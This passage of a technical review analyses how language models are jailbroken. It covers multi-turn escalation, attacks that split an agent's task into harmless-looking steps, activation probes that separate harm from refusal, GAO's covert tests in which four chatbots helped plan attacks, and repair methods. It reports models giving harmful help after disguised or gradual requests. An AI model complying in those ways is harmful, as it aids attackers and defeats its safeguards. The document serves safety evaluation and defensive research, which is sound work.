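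Ten exchanges still give an attacker many more chances than one, and Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts and conversations for the same harmful aims, with one attempt each. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. This is evidence that repeated attempts don't fully explain why conversations work better. However, the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked at least once. The single prompts came from a separate attack generator, so the attacks may also have differed in quality.

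### Agents that carry out tasks

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search files or post messages. Someone can ask an agent to do a harmful task all at once or split the task into steps that each look harmless. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, studied the second approach with an automated system called STING.

Their tests came from AgentHarm and covered 176 scenarios. These consist of 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, and different wordings of a task probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are less certain than 176 separate tasks would make them. STING tried up to 10 plans for each scenario, with up to 10 messages per plan, and stopped once a plan succeeded. AgentHarm's scoring gives partial credit for how much of the harmful task the agent completes. The average scores, out of 100, were:

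| Model | One prompt | Best of up to 5 plans | Best of up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude. For Gemini, the increase was only 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

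These comparisons give STING a large advantage because it could send up to 100 messages and keep the best score, while the other side had one prompt. STING also presented the task through an innocent-looking persona, whereas AgentHarm's prompts are openly malicious. The increase therefore combines the effects of benign framing, dividing the task, adapting to replies and trying again. A fairer comparison would give the single-prompt side 10 reworded prompts, each with an innocent persona, and keep the best score. Resending the original prompt would be a weak control because most of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly identical each time.

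As a control, Talokar and colleagues gave X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, the same tools and up to five plans. It scored between 2.2 and 27.0, worse than the single prompt on every model. Several attempts and a conversation are therefore not enough on their own to beat a single prompt, although an attack designed for chat may just be bad at getting agents to use tools. People also checked the two judges that guided STING. When the judges reported a refusal or a completed step, they were right at least 98% of the time, but they missed 6–7% of actual refusals and completed steps.

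Reasoning mattered here too. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 14.5% lower than the ordinary version in English. GPT-5.1 was safer with reasoning than without it, but slightly less safe at high reasoning effort than at medium.

The study also offers a good way to report results that depend on the number of attempts. Talokar and colleagues plot a discovery curve, which shows the share of scenarios in which at least one plan has succeeded after one plan, two plans and so on. They then add up the heights of the curve:

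D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

where D(s) is the share after s plans and S is the maximum number of plans. Suppose that two attacks both reach 60% after five plans. If one gets there with its first plan and the other gains 12 points with each plan, their totals are 3.0 and 1.8. The final success rate would hide this difference, which matters a great deal if an attacker risks being blocked after a few attempts. For a comparison with single messages, the tester should plot the curve by message as well as by plan.

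### Designing a matched comparison

Whether to correct for extra attempts depends on what the tester wants to know. A company deciding whether to use a model may only need to know how often a persistent attacker succeeds within a realistic number of messages. For that purpose, an attack that works by repetition is as serious as one that works by gradual persuasion. The correction is necessary when the tester wants to claim that the conversation itself made the model less cautious.

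To support that claim, the tester can give the same attacking program the same harmful aims and the same number of replies, say 10, in each of three conditions:

- **Repetition:** the program sends one unchanged request in 10 new chats.
- **Separate rewrites:** the program reads each reply and rewrites the request, but sends every version in a new chat.
- **Conversation:** the program adapts in the same way within one chat, so the model sees the earlier messages.

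If separate rewrites succeed more often than repetition, the program benefits from adapting its wording. If the conversation does better still, the shared history probably helps. Suppose, for illustration, that repetition succeeds 20% of the time, separate rewrites 45% and the conversation 60%. Comparing the conversation with a single unchanged request would show a gap of at least 40 points, but only 15 of those points depend on the model seeing the earlier messages. Those 15 points could come from any kind of history, so attributing them to gradual escalation still requires comparison with the unrelated and non-escalating conversations described in the previous section.

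Two attacks can get the same number of replies but ask for the harmful answer a different number of times. If a conversation uses seven of its 10 messages to prepare, only three remain for the harmful request, while separate rewrites get 10 direct attempts. This puts the conversation at a disadvantage, so a higher success rate for it would be more convincing. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, so the tester should also record how many messages asked for the harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks with the same number of replies can also use very different amounts of computation.

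The comparison also depends on what the judge reads. In a conversation, the model may refuse the last request after giving most of the dangerous information in earlier replies, and a judge that reads only the last reply would miss this. A judge that reads the whole conversation could add up fragments that it would never see together if it scored separate chats one at a time. The fairest solution is to give the judge all 10 replies in every condition and ask how much practical help they provide in total. People should then check a sample of the judge's scores from each condition separately, because the judge may make different mistakes on long conversations than on isolated answers.

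## Finding out whether the model misses the harm or sees it and complies

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, so that its activations resemble those for a harmless request, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway. The user gets the same answer in both cases, but a monitor that looks for harm in the activations could catch only the second failure.

A probe for harmfulness should score a successful attack about as low as a harmless request if the model missed the harm, and about as high as a blunt request that the model refuses if it registered the harm. The refusal signal should be weak in both cases, so the drop that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B during gradual attacks fits either explanation. An attack could also weaken the harm signal without removing it.

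### How a probe is trained

A researcher starts with requests labeled harmful or harmless and runs each one through the model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B. The researcher picks a layer and a token, usually the last one, because a token's activations can draw on everything before it. A common type of probe then turns the list h into a score between 0 and 1:

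score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This difference is a harm direction, and a new request's score is how far its activations point along that direction.

The last step is a test on new requests. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two sets, but that information may not be about harm, and the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

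Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that a probe can easily learn to detect something other than harmfulness. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training. But a probe for Llama 3.1 70B that had scored 99.4% on such requests classified 99.6% of AdvBench's harmful requests as harmless. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the familiar datasets, nearly as good as the probes.

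The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them. These probes had mostly learned how malicious requests are phrased. The models may still represent harm internally. Each of the probes' training sets combined one harmful source with one harmless source, and the difference in style between the two may have been easier to learn than the difference in harm.

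A low score can also mislead. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain requests, then tested them on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

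The probes read only the last token of each prompt, so their misses don't show that the templates hid the harm from the models. In 279 of the prompts they missed, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and the same probes flagged all 279 when applied to the tokens of that request. The harm signal was present earlier in those prompts and had faded by the end.

High scores in the middle of a prompt aren't reliable either. Flagging a prompt if any token scored high caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. A method that followed the activations through the whole prompt did better, recovering 90–95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagging 6–15% of the XSTest prompts. But the XSTest prompts had no templates around them, so this method may have partly detected the templates.

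### The final answer in a gradual attack

The main evidence that gradual escalation makes a model miss the harm comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025). The team studied Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts harmful answers by retraining the model so that its activations for harmful content differ sharply from the original ones.

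The team carried out five successful Crescendo conversations by hand and saved the final harmful answers. They then fed each answer back to the models, first with only the message that had prompted it, then adding earlier exchanges one at a time until the full conversation was included. The answer's wording stayed the same, so any change in the models' activations on it came from the earlier turns. A probe trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-message exchanges classified each token of the answer as harmful or harmless.

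As the team restored more of the conversation, the probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first restored exchange. With the full conversation restored, the answers were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing moved the answers back towards the harmful examples.

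Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the content of the history mattered, not its division into turns. Hiding the model's own earlier replies raised the harmful share clearly in some conversations and only slightly in others.

Circuit breakers gave little protection against automated Crescendo attacks, which, across ten harmful aims, succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the defended one. Its developers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks that the defense had not trained on. That figure comes from a different test, and each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten retries, so the fall from 64.2% to 54.2% is a fairer measure of the defense's effect. The effect also varied by aim. Attack success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one aim and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

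Bullwinkel and colleagues offer "a possible explanation" that the model complies because each message lacks explicit harm, which keeps the model's activations in a harmless region. Their experiment shows that the conversation history changes the activations. They did not test whether changing the activations directly would make the model refuse, so the shift could accompany compliance without causing it.

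Another limitation is that the researchers ran the probe on the tokens of the model's answer, which come after the model has started to comply. The probe therefore can't show how the model represented the last message when reading it. As the researchers acknowledge, the probe may also have picked up some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. They had five successful attacks and no failed ones, so they couldn't check whether the shift predicts success.

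### A strong harm signal alongside compliance

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the study that sorted prompts by aim and wording, Kwon also found that models complied despite a strong harm signal. The study's attack supplies the opening of the model's answer and leaves the user's request unchanged. It cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a harm probe, the harmful requests that the model answered under the attack scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Across four small models, the average for answered harmful requests was between 0.91 and 0.98.

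The probe read the last token of the prompt, which comes before anything the attack adds, so the attack could not change the probe's score, as Kwon points out. The experiment shows that a strong harm signal does not guarantee a refusal, but it cannot show what happens when an attacker disguises the request, because a disguise changes the text from which the model computes that signal.

Even here, the strength of the harm signal had some influence on whether Qwen refused. Under a weaker version of the attack, Qwen refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the probe's score predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

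Kwon also edited the activations while the model was writing its answer. Adding the harm direction raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Adding the difference between the model's usual state when refusing and its state under attack raised refusals to 74%, while a random edit of the same size had no effect. In both cases, editing the first half of the answer worked about as well as editing all of it. The model seems to fail in how it begins its answer rather than in how it reads the request.

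The probe has the weakness Wang and colleagues describe. Its scores averaged 0.97 on harmful requests with AdvBench's familiar phrasing, but only 0.49 on unsafe XSTest prompts, which are worded differently. Adding a second source of harmful examples to the training data made the probe more sensitive, but also raised its false alarm rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 12% to 64%. A score near 0.5 on a disguised request therefore would not show that the model had missed the harm, because unfamiliar phrasing could also produce that score.

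### Separate signals for harm and refusal

If the model can register harm and still comply, researchers should be able to change its harm and refusal signals independently. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. A chat model's input includes a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text. Removing them lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 96–100% to 59–85%, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms at these tokens.

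The researchers found that activations for harmful requests the models accepted resembled those for refused harmful requests at the last token of the request, but resembled those for harmless requests at the last marker. They averaged the differences at each position to get a harm direction from the first and a refusal direction from the second.

Adding either direction to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse them, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions represented different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The model's answer should switch from "No" to "Certainly" if the added direction makes it register harm, but stay "No" if the direction only makes it more inclined to refuse.

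The results matched this prediction. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests switched answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the researchers changed the signal and saw the model's judgment change.

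The harm and refusal directions were also geometrically dissimilar in Llama 2, with a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical. This is weaker evidence, since Kwon drew a similar conclusion from a similar number and later retracted it. Refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had exaggerated the difference.

Zhao and colleagues then measured the harm signal in successful jailbreaks. The table shows the share of these jailbreaks whose activations were still closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. An adversarial suffix is text, found by automated search, that the attacker adds after the request.

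| Model | Adversarial suffix | Jailbreak template | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes nearly always left the harm signal in place, and so did templates except in Qwen2. Persuasive rewording, which changes the request itself, removed the signal in 25–58% of cases. These shares depend on where the line between harmful and harmless is drawn. The researchers put it at the midpoint, which they concede may not be the right place. Both failures, missing the harm and complying despite detecting it, also occurred without any attack. When the models accepted plain harmful requests, the signal was still on the harmful side in 94% of cases for Llama 2, 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2.

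### Conflicting results from long conversations

Those experiments used single messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used similar methods to study three multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured at the end of the attacker's message, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the conversation went on. The harm direction also had little in common with the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

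This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. One probed the model's answer with a classifier trained on single exchanges, while the other probed the user's message. The second study's best results came from directions learned from the final turns of attack conversations, and these directions may partly reflect the attacking program's style. Its harmless test prompts also included questions such as where to find the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so a difference in topic could have helped separate them from the harmful ones.

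A probe can separate two sets of conversations perfectly even if the model treats both as harmless. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their evidence weakens the claim that gradual attacks hide the harm, but it does not show that the models recognized the harm and complied anyway.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a shift in the other direction under an attack that places examples of harmful compliance before the request. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations for the same request moved from the harmful side to the harmless side in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, the paper measured activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. That signal may have weakened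 while the models still represented the request as harmful.

Activations are not the only internal signal that researchers have used. GradSafe, an existing detector, pairs a message with the start of a compliant reply and calculates the gradient, which describes how training would change the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. The detector's score is

score = cos(gradient for this message, average gradient for known unsafe messages)

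where cos is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the 537 human-written jailbreaks that Scale AI published. They scored overlapping groups of up to three user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation.

The AUC was 0.98 when the harmless comparison conversations were synthetic and 0.76 when they came from real users. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Scoring each message separately worked best, with an AUC of 0.81, and combining the whole history lowered it to 0.74. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the signal, but on Qwen2.5 7B the full history worked best, and no setting had an AUC above 0.59.

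On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the detector's AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three. At 0.31, a successful attack scored lower than a harmless conversation about 69% of the time. This fits the idea that gradual escalation avoids the usual signs of harm. But the detector never received the model's replies, which are part of what the model processes in a real conversation and often contain the harmful material, so its failure doesn't show that the model missed the harm.

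### Which explanation fits which attack

All of this evidence comes from open models, most with under 10 billion parameters, so the table is a guide to what to test in a newer model.

| Kind of attack | Better-fitting explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | Registers the harm and complies (Kwon) | The request's harm score could not have changed |
| Adversarial suffix | Registers the harm and complies (Zhao and colleagues) | Only three older models |
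| Jailbreak template | Usually registers the harm (Zhao and colleagues, Doda) | Qwen2 lost the signal in nearly half of cases |
| Persuasive rewording | Both, depending on the request (Zhao and colleagues) | The shares depend on the cutoff |
| Many examples before the request | Undecided | The final token may reflect refusal, not harm |
| Gradual escalation | Undecided (Bullwinkel and colleagues against Husieva and Alvarez) | The studies probed different tokens with different probes |

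To separate the explanations for gradual escalation, a researcher needs final requests that a model refuses on their own or after an unrelated chat, but answers after a gradual approach. The harm direction should come from pairs of harmful and harmless requests that match in topic and phrasing, and work on conversations from sources not used to build it. The researcher then measures the harm signal at the end of the final request, before the model starts to answer.

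Simply adding more of the harm direction would not be a clean test. In Kwon's experiment, doing so restored some refusals even though the harm signal at the request was already strong. It would be better to set the signal to its normal level. If d is the harm direction scaled to length 1, and m is the signal's strength when the model refuses the same request alone, the edited activations are

h + (m − d · h) d

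If m is 5, the edit adds 4 to a signal at 1 and does nothing to a signal already at 5.

If the model missed the harm, the harm signal should be weak after the gradual approach, and restoring it should bring refusals back. If the model detected the harm, the harm signal should already be near m, and only restoring the refusal signal should bring refusals back. If the harm signal is weak but restoring it changes nothing, the weak signal would not be what led the model to comply.

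The researcher should also make random edits of the same size as the harm edit, and apply the harm edit to harmless requests after the same conversations. If either test also causes refusals, the harm edit is disrupting the model or making it refuse indiscriminately. The experiment requires access to a model's activations, so for most commercial models only the developer could run it.

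## Checking laboratory results against covert tests and recorded misuse

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, but they can open an ordinary account, pose as a dangerous user and see how the product responds. These covert tests avoid the odd vocabulary of public test sets and the risk that the prompts were in the model's training data. But they tend to lack the control conditions needed to show why a chatbot helped.

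### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO described the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

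GAO chose the four products from survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each product once. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. They obtained usable information from each product in under 12 hours.

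GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged the plans largely viable. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained factual errors, and that GAO modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested.

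MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from, GAO referred the company to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. A chatbot can give real help with a plan even if the investigator supplied the most difficult parts, but judging the chatbot by the finished plan would then overstate its contribution.

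### Too few tests and no comparison with web search

Four successes in four tests show that all four products could fail this way, but not how often they do. If each test independently had a 47% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons between products. More trials of the same design would not make the products fully comparable, because two of them faced a different scenario from the other two.

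Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that GAO had used paid US-based accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign accounts and moderates differently. Testers should therefore record the account type as well as the model version.

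Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline without a chatbot, so it could not measure uplift, which is how much more a user can do with the tool than without it. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet on its web page for the report, GAO says that the information was not new and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured only the time taken with chatbots. To support the comparison with weeks or months, GAO would have needed similar investigators to attempt the same scenarios with an ordinary search engine.

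The missing baseline matters a great deal for judging the danger, but less for judging whether the models behaved as intended. In its reply to GAO, OpenAI cited its rule on illicit intent, under which an answer can be a failure even if the user could have found all of it online. Whether the rule applied to a particular answer depends on what the investigators had revealed before the model gave it.

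### OpenAI's replay of the requests

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and sent the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts behind all three. IBTimes UK notes that GAO's report contains no independent verification of these claims.

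If the three responses were among the 325, OpenAI found a failure rate of about 0.9% per response. GAO counted the same test as one success out of one, because it counted goals achieved rather than individual responses. A similar disagreement arose with a company that GAO's Kevin Walsh did not name. Its representatives told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to a redirection towards something less harmful. Walsh responded that GAO had obtained the information anyway.

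A reviewer who scores each answer separately may find almost nothing wrong with a conversation that gave substantial help as a whole, because an answer that breaks no rule can still contribute to a harmful plan. A reviewer may also overstate the chatbot's help by crediting it with connections that the investigator made. To settle the dispute between OpenAI and GAO, reviewers would have to trace each important detail of the plan to the message in which it first appeared and note who wrote it.

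The replay is reasonable evidence that the old requests work less well on the newer model. It is weaker evidence about how Astra would handle a new investigator. In the original test, the investigator could read each reply before writing the next message. The replay uses messages written for a different model, but an investigator would have tried something else after Astra refused.

Three refusals are also a very small sample. If OpenAI sent each of the three prompts once, a model with a 63% chance of giving a bad answer each time would refuse all three about 5% of the time. A higher refusal rate on the full set isn't necessarily an improvement, since some of the requests may have been harmless by themselves. OpenAI could strengthen the result by letting outside testers adapt their messages to Astra and by including harmless requests on the same subjects.

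### What the tests can show about framing

GAO sensibly withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them, but this prevents readers from comparing the requests the chatbots refused with the ones they answered. The successful requests may have used milder wording, given a false purpose, escalated gradually or asked for something less specific.

Some of the prompts may just have been further attempts. If each of 300 prompts had an independent 1% chance of producing usable information, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, even if the framing never improved. As with STING's attacks on agents, the results reflect both how the investigators asked and how many times they could try.

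WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response to GAO. Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. This agrees with the laboratory experiments on benign framing, but it is a general statement about AI systems and doesn't show which techniques worked in GAO's tests.

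The tests are more informative about what happens after a refusal. All four services treated at least some requests as harmful, but none cut the investigator off in time to prevent them from getting usable information. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

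The models may not have lost their earlier suspicion, and the right fix depends on whether the investigator opened a new chat after a refusal. In a new chat, the model may have had no record of the refusal, and only a system that tracks the account across chats could have connected the two requests. If the investigator continued in the same chat, the model helped even though its own refusal was still in the conversation.

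Walsh drew a broader conclusion in a video interview produced by GAO. FedScoop quotes him as saying that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology". Four tests can't establish that, because a model may infer a hidden purpose in most conversations and still miss it in the few that an investigator with 12 hours needs. SpaceXAI claims nearly the opposite. It said in a statement quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that it has configured its model to refuse requests with harmful intent "even when that intent is hidden". Testing this would take both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that closely resemble them, because a model that refused anything ambiguous would also fit the description.

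GAO could make its results more useful without publishing any prompts. For each message, it could score how openly the message stated a harmful purpose and report whether the message began a new chat and whether the product refused, redirected or answered. Readers could then see whether the product answered more often as the purpose became less explicit. Anthropic has asked GAO for any further detail it can share, so that the company can reproduce the results.

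### When the user's hostility was visible

In another set of tests, the warning signs were obvious. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in which the testers showed hostility before asking for practical details. According to the results, published in March 2026, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, and Claude was one of the two that did not.

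This is a counterexample to the simple account that a model becomes guarded once harm is obvious. The testers gave the chatbots reason for caution before making the practical request, but many of the chatbots answered as if the two were unrelated. A reader could see the danger only by putting the messages together. A tester who rated how obvious the harm was from the last message alone might mistake many such requests for ordinary questions and wrongly conclude that the user had hidden the harm.

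It is also nearly the reverse of gradual escalation, because the alarming part came first. A model that reacts mainly to the latest message would be vulnerable to both patterns.

The published result shows that visible hostility was often not enough to prevent chatbots from helping, but the hostility may still have reduced how often they helped. Suppose that a chatbot answers a set of practical questions 95% of the time when a user asks them without preamble, and 60% of the time after hostile remarks (invented figures). The remarks would have reduced its help by 35 percentage points, yet it would still count among the chatbots that helped in more than half of their responses. Measuring the effect requires asking the same questions in new chats without the hostile remarks.

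Small differences between the chatbots may also be due to chance, so one with a rate slightly above 50% may be no worse than one slightly below. If repeated answers to the same scenario tend to agree, each chatbot's rate depends on little more than 18 independent observations, and the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 12 percentage points.

Deciding what counts as "help" is harder. Practical details are often public and useful to people with no bad intentions, so a chatbot that provides them may not have given an attacker much. But OpenAI's rule on illicit intent applies most directly to these requests, because the earlier messages are supposed to change the right answer to an otherwise harmless question. The main difficulty is judging how closely the hostility was connected to the request. An angry person may ask about something unrelated, and a model that refused every later question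 would be over-refusing. A fair test would have people who don't know the chatbots' answers rate how strongly each conversation points to a harmful plan, then check whether refusals rise with that rating.

Claude's result suggests that chatbots of that period could have avoided the failure. It doesn't show whether the difference came from the model's training, its standing instructions or a separate filter. Refusals alone also don't show whether a chatbot connected the hostility to the request or was cautious about the whole subject. Sending a clearly harmless question after the same hostile remarks would help distinguish these two explanations.

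A few months later, GAO obtained attack information from four products, including Claude. The tests used different scenarios and perhaps different versions, so this isn't evidence that Claude got worse. A chatbot could respond well to users who are openly hostile and still help those who hide their hostility, so a tester who runs only one kind of test could misjudge the chatbot.

### An espionage campaign with a hidden purpose

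GAO's investigators and the other testers were only pretending to be dangerous. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude and hidden the purpose of the work from it, so this kind of concealment also happens outside experiments.

We can't tell from one case how common this is, and a larger collection of disclosed cases could easily mislead. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers state their purpose openly and 50 conceal it, and a model helps 1% of the first group and 60% of the second. The model then helps 10 open attackers and 30 who hid their purpose, so three quarters of the successful cases involve concealment, although fewer than 5% of the attackers tried it. The company may also detect one kind of misuse more easily than the other, which would distort the record further.

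A company would have to include the attempts its model refused to estimate how much concealment helps real attackers. It could draw a sample from all the accounts it has investigated for misuse, rate how openly each user stated their purpose, and compare how much help the open and concealed groups received. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of concealment, because skilled attackers may be both more likely to conceal their purpose and better at other techniques.

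The company is better placed to run the experiment. In a closed test environment, it could give the model the tasks from a recorded case in three versions: one stating the true purpose, one stating the attackers' false purpose, and one stating no purpose. If the model did the work as readily with no stated purpose as with the false one, the deception would have added little, and the weakness would be that the model does these tasks for people who don't explain why they want them done.

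## Choosing a repair and counting its false alarms

Developers can address these weaknesses by training the model differently or adding a monitor that can block its answers. The repairs differ mainly in whether they judge the answer alone, the answer in the context of the conversation, or the whole conversation. (Turning on reasoning may also help, as it did for Grok in Cisco's tests.) Any of these repairs can also refuse or delay harmless users, and because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can affect far more harmless users than attackers.

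### Judging the answer instead of the user's intent

To illustrate the problem, Yuan and colleagues describe two requests to o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the request that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full. The details would have been equally useful to an attacker in either case, so OpenAI began training its models on the safety of their answers, a method it calls safe-completions.

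The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety under OpenAI's policy, both from 0 to 1. A seriously dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A polite refusal can still earn something, because h includes indirect help such as safer alternatives.

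Because the two scores are multiplied, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Suppose a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a more detailed one has h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 (invented scores). The detailed answer earns 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 for the general answer, which is fully safe. The result of training therefore depends heavily on how strictly the scoring model treats borderline answers.

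Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. Obvious harm is still meant to change the response, because under the policy, as under the Model Spec, the model should refuse a user who clearly states a harmful intention.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model judged their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, the safe-completion model was safer than the model trained to refuse. It was about as safe on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. In a separate check of 2,000 prompts, people rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time.

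GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than safety training. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where the judge rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale in the controlled comparison. Much of the gain may come from better refusals, because the average covers only safe answers, and the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2.

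Safe-completion training doesn't produce a detector, so it has no recall (the share of attacks caught) or false-alarm rate. It also adds no separate check that would delay the answer. Its main weakness here is that the reward covers only one prompt and one answer, and the main experiments include no multi-turn attacks. An attacker might collect several answers that are each general enough to be safe, then combine them.

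*ALTSTEER* describes a more cautious variant, which keeps the model's decision to refuse and adds explanations and constructive alternatives. That could make refusals more useful, but it wouldn't help when the model doesn't refuse a disguised request.

### Judging the answer together with the conversation

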